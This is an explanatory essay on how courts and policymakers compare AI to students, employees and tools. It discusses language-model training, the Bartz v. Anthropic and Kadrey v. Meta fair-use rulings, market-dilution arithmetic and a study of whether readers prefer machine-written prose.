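# Comparing AI to Human Learners, Employees and Tools in Law and Policy

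## How courts reason by analogy, and how a language model learns

People arguing about artificial intelligence in law and policy often compare it to a person or a tool. A company sued for copying novels to build an AI system may reply that it did what any student does when reading them. A customer who acted on a chatbot's wrong advice may say that the firm should answer for the chatbot as it would for a clerk. Most of these disputes concern large language models, which can write and answer questions because developers have trained them on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Legislators mostly wrote the rules on copyright, privacy and employment without such programs in mind, so judges borrow existing rules for people and things, and the comparison they choose can decide the case.

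An older dispute shows how the choice of analogy can affect legal protection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, and it protects a sealed letter better than a postcard, which anyone along the delivery route can read. When email arrived, the Department of Justice argued that it was like a postcard. Some courts took the comparison at face value and gave email less protection, as the law professor Ryan Calo recounts in *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2017). Calo also describes how the US aviation regulator decided that drones were aircraft, which severely limited deliveries by drone. If it had likened them to carrier pigeons, it would have had no authority over them.

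### From a settled case to a new one

*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) describes the traditional account, in which a lawyer notices a relevant similarity between an earlier decision and the case at hand and argues that the court should decide the new case the same way. *Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021) breaks this into five steps: (1) the earlier case has certain characteristics; (2) the new case shares some of them and may have others of its own; (3) the law treated the earlier case in a certain way; (4) some principle explains why; and (5) the new case should be treated the same way because the principle covers it too. Sunstein calls finding the principle the crucial and hardest step.

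Edward Levi's classic *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* traces reasoning by analogy through a line of cases about dangerous products. The Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Reasoning* asks how courts should treat a car if they have held that a train is inherently dangerous and a wagon is not. A car has an engine and moves fast, like a train, but it also uses the public road and carries a few people wherever the driver wants to go, like a wagon. Courts can answer only by identifying why trains got the stricter rule, because listing more similarities won't settle the question. The car belongs with the train if the reason is that a badly made machine kills people when it fails at speed, but with the wagon if the reason has to do with companies that run heavy traffic over their own tracks.

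New York's highest court faced a real version of this in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), after a wooden wheel on a Buick collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the manufacturer owed the owner a duty of care. A car built to go fifty miles an hour would plainly endanger life if a wheel was weak, and he thought that precedents from the stagecoach era did not fit modern travel.

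Two things are analogous only with respect to a particular issue. Grant Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, observes that a knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. He also explains why analogies are weaker than precedents. A court must follow a precedent that covers its case unless it can distinguish or overrule it, but it need not extend a precedent to a merely similar case, especially if it finds the original reasoning unpersuasive. Some analogies are also closer than others. If people may lawfully consent to a tattoo, they may presumably consent to a decorative brand. The comparison between boxing and sadomasochistic acts is more remote, although in both one person deliberately hurts another.

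The same method can also show that two cases that look alike should come out differently. Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, calls this argument by disanalogy, where a disanalogy is a difference between two things that bears on whether the same rule should apply to both. Brewer's example is *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts contract case. A stranger had nursed a dying man, and the man's father later promised to repay the expenses but broke his promise. Earlier judges had written that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable. Chief Judge Parker noticed that in all those cases the person making the promise had once owed a legal debt, which some law, such as bankruptcy law, had later cancelled. The father had never owed anything, so Parker read the old rule more narrowly. In effect, he changed "any F is H" (any morally binding promise is enforceable) to "anything that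 is both F and G is H", with G standing for the cancelled debt.

Brewer separates the rule that links the two cases from the rationale that justifies the rule. With AI, most of the difficulty is in the rationale, which is the purpose the rule serves for people. A comparison between a person and a machine holds only if that purpose also applies to the machine.

People are often tempted to skip this step. Sunstein notes that analogies often work through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. This helps a court with several judges and limited time. It also means that the reason for a rule may never have been written down, because nobody needed to state it while every case involved human beings.

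### Student, savant, employee and tool

Four figures recur in arguments about AI, and each brings its own rule along.

A student reads books, learns from them and later writes something new. Nobody needs a licence to learn from a book, and the usual reason is that learning spreads knowledge and leaves the author's work intact.

A savant has one extraordinary ability, often of memory, and marked limits elsewhere. Writers on AI use the comparison in two senses. Sometimes they mean perfect recall. A model that can reproduce a novel resembles a person who knows the novel by heart, and no court treats a good memory as an unlawful copy. At other times they mean uneven ability, since a model may do expert work on one task and fail at an easier one. The second sense mostly concerns how far anyone should rely on the model unchecked, and has little to do with copying.

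Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, commonly on the grounds that the employer gives the orders, takes the profit and can pay. The law does not treat a tool as acting for anyone. If someone injures a neighbour with a hammer, the neighbour sues that person, or perhaps the manufacturer if the head flew off.

Scholars were cataloguing such comparisons before the main court rulings on AI training. In 2023, Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, sorting them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. Maas also noted which issues each one brings to policymakers' attention. Calling AI a tool raises reliability and engineering, calling it a substitute for labour raises retraining and compensation, and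 calling it a legal entity raises the question of whether the law should give it some form of personhood for practical reasons. The survey lists the "idiot savant" as one kind of mind. It has no entry for the student or the employee, though both comparisons have since become common in litigation. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) mentions a paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight distinct ways of describing AI in human terms.

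Metaphors can influence people's judgements. Calo cites an experiment in which the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of an imaginary city with rising crime. When the text described crime as a virus, 56 percent of recommendations were for more enforcement and the rest for social reform. When it described crime as a wild beast, the share for enforcement rose to 74 percent. That is a large shift, but as Maas points out, most recommendations were for enforcement either way.

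Scholars disagree about which comparison fits. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, Richards and Smart (2016) want courts to treat robots as tools, and say lawyers should reject "at all costs" the idea that robots are just like people, which they call the Android Fallacy. Calo is less sure. He searched the editors' summaries of US court decisions for the word "robot" and found that judges consistently use it to mean a machine that resembles a person but has no discretion. Judges write that a trial judge must not be a robot, that a witness who sounds robotic should not be trusted, and that someone under another's robotic control may escape blame for a crime. Calo objects that this picture of robots is out of date, because a machine that runs on a program can still behave in ways nobody planned. He also objects to judges using the word to deny that the people in these cases, many of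 them already marginalised, acted for themselves.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, doubts that AI has a fixed essence that an analogy could capture. He thinks lawyers should look at how people use a technology, which changes. He expects people to substitute robots and AI programs for human beings only in certain ways and for certain purposes, and he expects this "substitution effect" to be unstable and often opportunistic. If he is right, it would not be surprising for a company to sell its software as a worker and then call it a tool once somebody gets hurt. Technical vocabulary makes such switches easier. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that an "agent" in early AI research was a system that chose actions to score well on some measure, and that "memory" meant stored data. In an advertisement or a policy speech, both words suggest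 a person.

### What happens in training

Whether "student" is a fair description of a model depends partly on how developers train it. They show it examples and adjust it so that its predictions improve. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain that runs from creative works to new text or images, then feeds back into itself because developers use ratings of a model's output to adjust it further. The paper divides the chain into stages because different people make legally significant choices at each one.

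Before a language model can be trained, someone has to copy the works into digital files and gather the files into a dataset. Software then cuts the text into short segments called tokens. A common word may be a single token, while "serendipity" might become "seren" and "dipity". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary and a list of numbers that represents how it relates to other tokens. After this, the computer does arithmetic on these numbers.

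A language model is, in effect, a very large formula, and the numbers in it that determine its behaviour are called weights. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, illustrate this with a toy model that classifies a temperature in New York as above or below average. Its one weight is the city's average temperature, and training it means calculating that average from past records. A modern language model can have billions of weights, which start out as random numbers.

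Training then repeats one small procedure a vast number of times. Given the words "It is raining", a model might put the probability of "outside" coming next at 70 percent and of "inside" at 5 percent. The training program checks which word really follows in the text and computes an error score, called the loss. The usual score for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the text continues with "outside", the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If it continues with "inside", the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, so a confident wrong guess costs far more. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then works backwards through the model and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

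new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

The program does this for batches of dozens to hundreds of examples until it has gone through the dataset. No one writes grammar or history into the model. The finished model is a set of numbers that Cooper and colleagues describe as holding "echoes" of the training examples. Some echoes are strong enough for the model to reproduce a text closely, which researchers call memorisation.

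Developers usually then adjust the weights further using smaller datasets and people's ratings of the model's answers. They save the finished weights in a file and load it onto servers. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands can run at once from the same weights. When a user types a request, an instance computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The tokens it adds make up the output.

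Some of this does resemble learning. The model improves through exposure to examples, can handle sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, and does not consult the training texts when it answers. Lawyers and computer scientists discussed the phrase "models learn like children do" at the 2023 workshop, and Cooper and colleagues grant that both children and models are skilled imitators. But they also list differences. Making a model bigger makes it learn better, and nothing in a child's development corresponds to that. Children also find abstract structures in the world that go beyond statistical patterns, by mechanisms for which Cooper and colleagues saw no equivalent in machine learning. Because that last point is a 2023 judgement about a fast-moving field, it is safer to base an argument on how training works than on what models cannot yet do.

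A child can also read a book without a digital copy, whereas a developer needs one to train a model on it. An actor memorises a script on purpose, but nothing in the training procedure marks out the passages that a model will later be able to repeat. For these reasons Cooper and colleagues treat "learn" and "memorise" as technical terms, distinct from the everyday words. They add that whether models are human-like matters less for regulation than people suppose. This fits the account of analogy above, because a judge can ask why the law lets people read freely without settling what goes on inside a model's weights.

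### Scale, copyability and lack of accountability

Three differences between models and people bear on many of these comparisons.

Scale means that a model takes in and produces far more than any person could. Someone who reads a book a week for fifty years will finish about 2,600 books, while Lee and colleagues describe systems that train on millions of examples of human creativity. The freedom to read and remember arguably depends on people reading slowly, forgetting most of what they read and producing a limited number of books in a lifetime, limits that nobody had to write into the rule.

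Copyability means a developer can duplicate a trained model exactly and cheaply, because its weights are a file. If an experienced accountant leaves for a rival, the firm has to spend years training another. A software company can put the same weights on a thousand servers in an afternoon, and every instance will have the same skills and faults.

Lack of accountability means that the law cannot make the model itself bear the consequences of what it does. A van driver who runs someone over may owe damages, lose their job or go to prison, and knowing this makes them drive more carefully. The software in a driverless van has no money to lose and would not be deterred by losing a licence, so the victim has to find a person or company to hold responsible. Balkin lists candidates including the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer and the programmers, and warns that it may be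 hard to show that any of them intended the injury or could have foreseen how it would happen.

None of these differences automatically defeats a comparison. A difference matters when it removes the reason for the rule that someone wants to borrow. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, the fact that its software was trained on a million books is irrelevant to the pedestrian's injury claim. Lee and colleagues urge courts to beware of metaphors that give too-easy answers, and asking why a rule exists is a practical way to follow that advice.

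### Fair use

Much of the argument about students takes place within the US doctrine of fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act has judges consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a table of facts; how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was; and the effect on the market for the work or on its value. Judges weigh the four together, so a defendant who copied entire books may still win. The answer can also vary along the supply chain. Lee and colleagues point out that whether an output is fair use can depend on how the developer assembled the training data. A lawyer who likens training to reading is mostly arguing about the first factor, purpose,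 while an opponent who replies that no reader could write a thousand rival books in a week is arguing about the fourth, the effect on the market.

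## Training compared to teaching schoolchildren: Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on whether a company may train a language model on copyrighted books without the authors' permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (23 June), Judge William Alsup compared the model to a reader, an aspiring writer and schoolchildren learning to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (25 June), Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren inapt. Both companies won on training, and both judges thought that training put the books to a very different use from reading them. They disagreed about whether the number of competing books a model can produce should matter legally.

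### Three uses of the same books

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sources, at least five million of them from Library Genesis. From 2024 it also bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and paid contractors to cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw the paper away. It put all these files in a central library that it meant to keep forever. Its engineers chose sets of books from the library and copied them again to train particular models.

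Anthropic argued that everything it did served one purpose, training. Alsup found three separate uses and applied the four fair-use factors to each.

| Use | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount copied | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | For Anthropic | For the authors | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Fair use |
| Scanning bought books | Strongly for Anthropic | Slightly for the authors | For Anthropic | Neutral | Fair use |
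| Keeping pirated copies | For the authors | For the authors | For the authors | For the authors | Not fair use |

Alsup allowed the scans because Anthropic had paid for each book, the digital file replaced the paper copy, and nobody outside the company received it. This reasoning had nothing to do with AI. He treated the file as if it were the printed book, and cited earlier rulings that let people change a copy's format for convenience, such as the Supreme Court's 1984 decision allowing viewers to tape a television programme and watch it later.

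Anthropic had no such excuse for the pirated copies. It could have bought the books, and it kept the files even after deciding that it would never train on them. Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating a book that was for sale, even if it deleted the file straight after training, but he didn't need to decide the question.

The training ruling also depended on the fact that the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books, but he still ruled for Anthropic because software filtered their output before it reached users. He wrote that it would have been a different case if infringing text had reached users.

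Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies, the part of the case that cost Anthropic money. US law lets a copyright owner claim a fixed sum per work instead of proving a loss, usually between $750 and $150,000. For the 482,460 works on the final settlement list, the total would be between about $362 million and $72 billion. The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

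Under the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before fees and costs, and must destroy the pirated files of the listed books. By April 2026, rights holders had filed claims for 91.3 percent of the works. Rights holders give up claims about past copying, including copying for training, but keep any claim about Claude's outputs or about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery in a copyright suit and notes that several people have appealed the approval. The payment was for how Anthropic obtained its books. Because the parties settled, no higher court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training or the comparisons he used to reach it.

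### The reader, the aspiring writer and the schoolchildren

In Bartz, the authors suing Anthropic introduced the comparison between training and education. They argued that using books to train Claude was like using books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. Judge Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that readers may have to pay to get a book, but that making them pay each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing "would be unthinkable".

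The authors also complained that the models had absorbed the creative parts of their books, not just facts and grammar. Alsup imagined a person who reads all the modern classics, memorises them and then writes in a blend of their styles. That person would not break the law, because copyright protects particular expression and leaves style and method free to use. He concluded that the models had trained "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", to make something different from the books, not to replace them.

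In Bartz, Judge Alsup compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren when he discussed the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. The authors suing Anthropic said that training would lead to an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed they were right, but answered that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". He added that Congress did not write the Copyright Act to protect authors from competition.

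Under the first factor, purpose, the comparison supports the point that learning from a book is a different activity from selling or copying it for others to read. That point applies fairly well to a model as long as the model doesn't reproduce the book for its users. Under the fourth factor, Alsup used the comparison to argue that competition from those who learned from a book doesn't count, however much of it there is. This is a much bigger claim, and whether it holds for models depends on why the law ignores competition from former pupils.

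The usual reason is that copyright exists to get new works written, and a pupil who becomes a novelist is one of the people it is supposed to encourage. New novelists also arrive slowly, because each needs years of practice and then months or years per book, and most pupils never publish a novel. Since no pupil could write twenty novels a week, judges never had to ask whether the rule should still apply if they could.

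Alsup considered the objection that computers should not be free to do everything people do. The plaintiffs relied on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a trial judge had rejected Ross's fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a rival research service. Alsup replied that Ross's tool only found existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. The Third Circuit, an appeals court, upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, an organisation of creators, argues that the appeals court's reasoning also threatens companies whose models do write new text.

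Their worry may be premature. According to the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), the Ross decision was the first federal appeals ruling on AI training. The judges found Ross's use of the material to build a competing search engine "minimally transformative, at best". Alsup and Chhabria both thought training a general language model was far more transformative, so the ruling leaves much room for disagreement about models that write novels.

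### Why Chhabria called the comparison inapt

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books to train its Llama models, but found licensing harder than it expected. It then downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer books for free download regardless of copyright.

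Chhabria reached the same result as Alsup on the purpose of the use but rejected his comparison. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading it, so Meta's use had the same purpose as the book's ordinary use. Chhabria offered his own version, in which a professor copies a book for a student, who learns from it and goes on to do great things. He rejected both comparisons because a model learns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read, and because the professor helps one student, while Meta built a tool that anybody can use, with the potential to "exponentially multiply creative expression".

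Both differences counted in Meta's favour, because they made training look less like reading and so more transformative. Meta won on the first factor partly because training was unlike learning, even though Anthropic had won on it because training was like learning. The comparison probably mattered little to that factor, since the result was the same without it.

The difference did matter for the market. Chhabria wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person produce countless competing books with "a miniscule fraction of the time and creativity" otherwise needed. He accused Alsup of using an "inapt analogy" to dismiss the most important fair use factor. The scale that made Meta's tool so useful also meant it could hurt authors.

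Chhabria considered three ways in which training might damage the market for a book. First, the model might reproduce the book, so that people read the output instead. He rejected this on the facts, since neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Second, authors might lose the licence fees that AI companies would otherwise pay for training data. He rejected this as circular, because anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence, so authors would win every time if the missing fee counted as harm. Alsup had also refused to count lost licence fees.

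The remaining possibility is what he called market dilution, the harm to authors from a flood of competing works, even where none of them copies protected expression. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training on copyrighted books makes a model better at writing long texts.
2. People use the model to produce books quickly and in large numbers.
3. Some readers buy those books instead of books by human authors, or never notice the human authors' books among so many others.
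4. Authors earn less, and fewer people write.

Judge Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey* that "indirect substitution is still substitution". If a reader buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one, the human author loses a sale, even if the two books share no sentences.

Chhabria expected some authors to suffer more than others. He thought people who want an Agatha Christie novel would still buy one, but large numbers of machine-written mysteries might prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He considered news articles and gardening books more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He explained that earlier courts had paid little attention to this kind of harm because most cases involved one new work and one old one, and a single vaguely similar book rarely does much damage.

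The US Copyright Office had by then endorsed the same theory while admitting that it was uncharted territory.

### Why Meta won anyway

Chhabria spent several pages explaining how authors could win with a market dilution argument, but he ruled against the plaintiffs because they had barely made it. Neither their complaint nor their own request for judgment mentioned dilution. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales in the period after Meta released Llama 3. The plaintiffs answered with a short passage from their own expert, who cited articles about AI-generated books appearing on Amazon.

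Chhabria wanted to know much more than that, including whether Llama itself could write such books or only other companies' models could. He also wanted to know whether the books competed with a comic memoir or a collection of short stories, how many sales they had taken, and how much worse the problem would be than if Meta had trained its models without copyrighted books. The last question matters because authors must show harm from the copying of their books, and a model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might also write novels that people buy.

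Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but once it produced evidence of no market harm, the authors needed some evidence of their own. Because training was so transformative, they had to win the fourth factor decisively. Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the training claim. He conceded that his finding on market harm might be "in significant tension with reality". The ruling bound only the thirteen authors. He wrote that it established only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and lacked evidence for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. A separate claim, that Meta had uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them, was still pending.

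Chhabria's discussion of dilution was therefore not necessary to the result. Other judges may find it or Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren persuasive, but none has to follow either, because one trial court's ruling does not bind another.

*Training on Trial*, a 2026 law journal article, points out that the judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a separate use and reached a separate conclusion about it. Chhabria thought that downloading had to be judged by its purpose, and that calling it piracy assumed the conclusion, because a fair-use inquiry is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. The facts may partly explain the difference, because Anthropic had kept books it never intended to train on, while the thirteen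 authors suing Meta could not show that it had done the same.

### What the difference in scale does to sales

A small calculation shows what the two judges disagreed about. Suppose that 1,000 novels are on sale in some genre and that readers buy 1,000,000 copies a year, or 1,000 copies of each. The same method works for any market.

If a school class produces one extra novelist, who publishes a book every five years, that adds 0.2 novels per year. Average sales per novel fall by 0.02 percent, to about 999.8 (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000.2). Nobody would notice the drop, and it would be silly to make the school pay for it.

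Suppose instead that one person uses a language model to publish 20 novels a week, or 1,040 a year. If readers treat them like any other novel, 2,040 novels now share the same million sales. Each sells about 490 copies, and the human authors lose 51 percent of their sales to one person.

Readers may well like the machine-written novels less. If each one attracts only a twentieth of the demand of a human novel, the 1,040 new books count for as much as 52 ordinary ones. Sales per human novel fall to 1,000,000 ÷ 1,052, or about 951, which is a drop of 5 percent. In general:

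sales per human novel = total sales ÷ (human novels + weight × machine novels)

where the weight is the demand for a machine novel as a fraction of the demand for a human one.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that total demand is fixed, so every sale of a machine-written novel replaces a sale of another novel. If cheap novels made people read more, the loss would shrink. With 500,000 additional sales in the case where readers treat all novels alike, each human novel would sell about 735 copies, and the loss would be 26 percent instead of 51. The second is the weight, which measures how readily readers substitute a machine-written book for a human one. For a celebrity's memoir it might be close to zero, and a million machine-written memoirs would then do little or no harm. The average loss also doesn't show how losses differ among writers. Chhabria guessed that new writers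 would lose more than established ones.

His question about the alternative also affects the estimate of harm. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright books could write novels with a weight of one fortieth, half the earlier figure, human novels would sell about 975 copies each even if the company had copied nothing protected. The copying would cause only the further fall from 975 to 951, about 2.5 percent. An expert who attributed the full 5 percent to the copying would report twice the harm it caused.

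Alsup's defenders can fairly object to comparing one class with one prolific publisher. Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and there are many classes. A thousand classes, each producing a novel every five years, would add 200 novels a year and cut average sales by 17 percent. Schools also taught nearly everyone who wrote the original 1,000 novels. Education has produced most of the competition that authors have ever faced, and copyright law has allowed all of it.

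But the same test gives a worse result for the machine. If a hundred people each published 1,040 novels a year, and each of those novels counted as one twentieth of a human novel, sales per human novel would fall by 84 percent. Falling sales also limit competition from human writers in a way that doesn't apply to machines. A novel takes a person months or years, so when sales fall far enough, some people stop writing and fewer new books appear. Someone who can produce a novel for a few dollars has a reason to publish it even if it sells ten copies. This difference seems a better objection to the schoolchildren comparison than the raw number of books.

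### Do readers actually prefer machine-written prose?

The calculation depends on its weight, and one experiment offers some evidence about that weight. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of each author's style.

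In a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors as ebooks and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They kept the passages that the writers had to imitate out of the training data and checked that the models were not reciting text from the books.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from a machine. The writers never judged their own work. Participants judged which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written, making 10,920 comparisons in all. The table gives the odds ratios, which are the odds that a reader picks the machine's passage divided by the odds that the reader picks the human's. A ratio above 1 favours the machine.

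| Readers and question | Models given instructions only | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| MFA-trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios can make preferences look stronger than they are. On quality, trained readers picked the fine-tuned model's passage 58 percent of the time (an odds ratio of 1.87), and general readers picked it 70 percent of the time (5.42). The result for trained readers is still a striking reversal, since they had strongly preferred human writing to that of models given only instructions. General readers already thought those models wrote better than the human writers, though they saw no difference in style. Fine-tuning also removed the usual signs of machine writing. A detection program flagged 97 percent of the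 passages from models given only instructions and 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison understates the cost of producing a book with AI, because someone would still have to turn the raw text into a coherent book.

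There are other reasons to be careful about what this implies for sales. A 450-word passage doesn't have to sustain a plot. The human competitors were talented writers imitating famous ones, and Rushdie did not take part. General readers agreed very little about quality. None of the readers were spending their own money or knew which passages were machine-written, whereas people choosing a novel usually see a name on the cover. But the models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the results probably understate how well a machine can write now.

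The experiment bears on Chhabria's guess that well-known authors would be fairly safe because their readers want books by them in particular. If readers cannot tell a cheap imitation from the author's own writing, or prefer the imitation, a distinctive style may protect an author less than Chhabria supposed. This probably matters most for authors whose readers read them for their voice but don't follow them as personalities.

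The experiment is less helpful on his question about what the copying adds. The gap between the two columns shows that training on an author's own books makes a model much better at imitating that author. But the models in the left-hand column had also trained on vast amounts of copyrighted text, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would write without any. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's works to produce imitations should not be fair use, and that general-purpose models have a stronger claim to it. Chhabria similarly suggested in a footnote that training a model designed to produce competing books could be less transformative than training a general one.

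### The reply that copyright does not forbid competition

Alsup's best argument doesn't depend on the comparison to schoolchildren. Copyright gives an author control over a particular text, and has never given anyone control over a genre. Meta made the same argument in its own case. It has since become one of the main points of dispute in a larger case in New York, which combines lawsuits by authors, publishers and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution.

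Kang's organisation, the Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition" and argues that the fourth factor covers only uses that substitute for protected expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if they copy nothing from her books, even if readers turn to them instead. On the other side, the Association of American Publishers warns that its members could lose revenue and visibility. Entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre novelists worry about losing sales on Amazon.

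The reply is clearly right that if a company trained a model only on books it had licensed, and customers used it to publish ten thousand romances, no romance author could sue over the competition alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept the equivalent point about people, that a thousand writers who read Barbara Cartland and then write romances compete with her without infringing copyright.

They argue that a model is not in the same position as those writers, because "humans read; AI systems copy". Reading a book involves no copying, so fair use never comes up, but a developer needs an excuse for the copies that training requires. When deciding whether to excuse that copying, a judge must consider its effect on the market, which is the fourth factor in the statute. It doesn't follow that the competing novels are themselves illegal. Chhabria also distinguished the older cases that protect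 competition, in which companies copied a games console maker's code to learn how to build compatible products. Those companies had no use for the creative expression in the code, whereas a language model writes better novels because it trained on the expression in other people's novels.

I find this answer persuasive as far as the text of the law goes, but it leaves a practical problem.

A student who photocopies a library book to study how its plot works, and then writes a bestselling thriller, has also made a copy that led to a competing work. If competition counts against fair use, the student's defense gets weaker as the thriller sells more copies. Chhabria's safeguard is that one rival book rarely does enough damage to matter. That is true, but he gave no figure for how much damage would be enough, so a judge faced with the 5 percent loss in the example above would have little guidance.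 The Authors Alliance told the New York court that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", and a rule that depends on an unstated amount of competition could well be used against human writers.

Mass Law Blog, which also criticises the dilution theory, suggests that if the harm is real, Congress could deal with it better through collective or compulsory licensing. AI companies would then pay authors under a general scheme, and judges would not have to estimate lost sales book by book. This would avoid the photocopying student's problem, but until Congress acts, judges have only the four fair use factors.

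Alsup and Chhabria disagree about the purpose of copyright. Alsup thinks it exists to advance original works, and that a larger supply of books is not an injury it was meant to prevent. For him, the comparison to schoolchildren therefore holds however many competing books appear. Chhabria thinks copyright exists to preserve the incentive for human beings to create, so machine-written books that drive people out of writing do harm even if readers enjoy them. In his view, the comparison fails if the authors can prove lost sales, because a single user can produce more competing books than any class of pupils could.

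## Training compared to a writer copying out Hemingway: the US government's opposing positions

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a child, and no higher court has chosen between them. Parts of the US government have also taken opposing sides. In May 2025, a month before the two rulings, the Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a court in New York that Chhabria's reasoning would have made the writer Joan Didion liable for typing out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager.

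### The Copyright Office's two answers

The U.S. Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress, but it doesn't decide lawsuits. In August 2023 it asked the public questions about AI and received more than 10,000 comments. Its report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), accepts that training a general model on a large and varied collection of works will often be transformative. But it rejects the argument that training is transformative because it resembles human learning, for two reasons.

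The first is that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. A student can't copy every book in the library for her own education. She has to buy or borrow the books, and the Office saw no reason to give a computer more freedom than she has.

This objection is correct, but it mostly concerns how the learner gets the book, so a developer can meet most of it by paying for one copy of everything. The developer must still copy each book again to train on it, which a student doesn't have to do. Judge Alsup, who liked the comparison with human readers, reached a similar result when he allowed Anthropic's scans of books it had bought and ordered a trial over the pirated ones.

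The second reason is that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personality and experience. AI models are trained on perfect copies, which a computer can analyse almost instantly, and the resulting model can write faster and on a larger scale than any person could.

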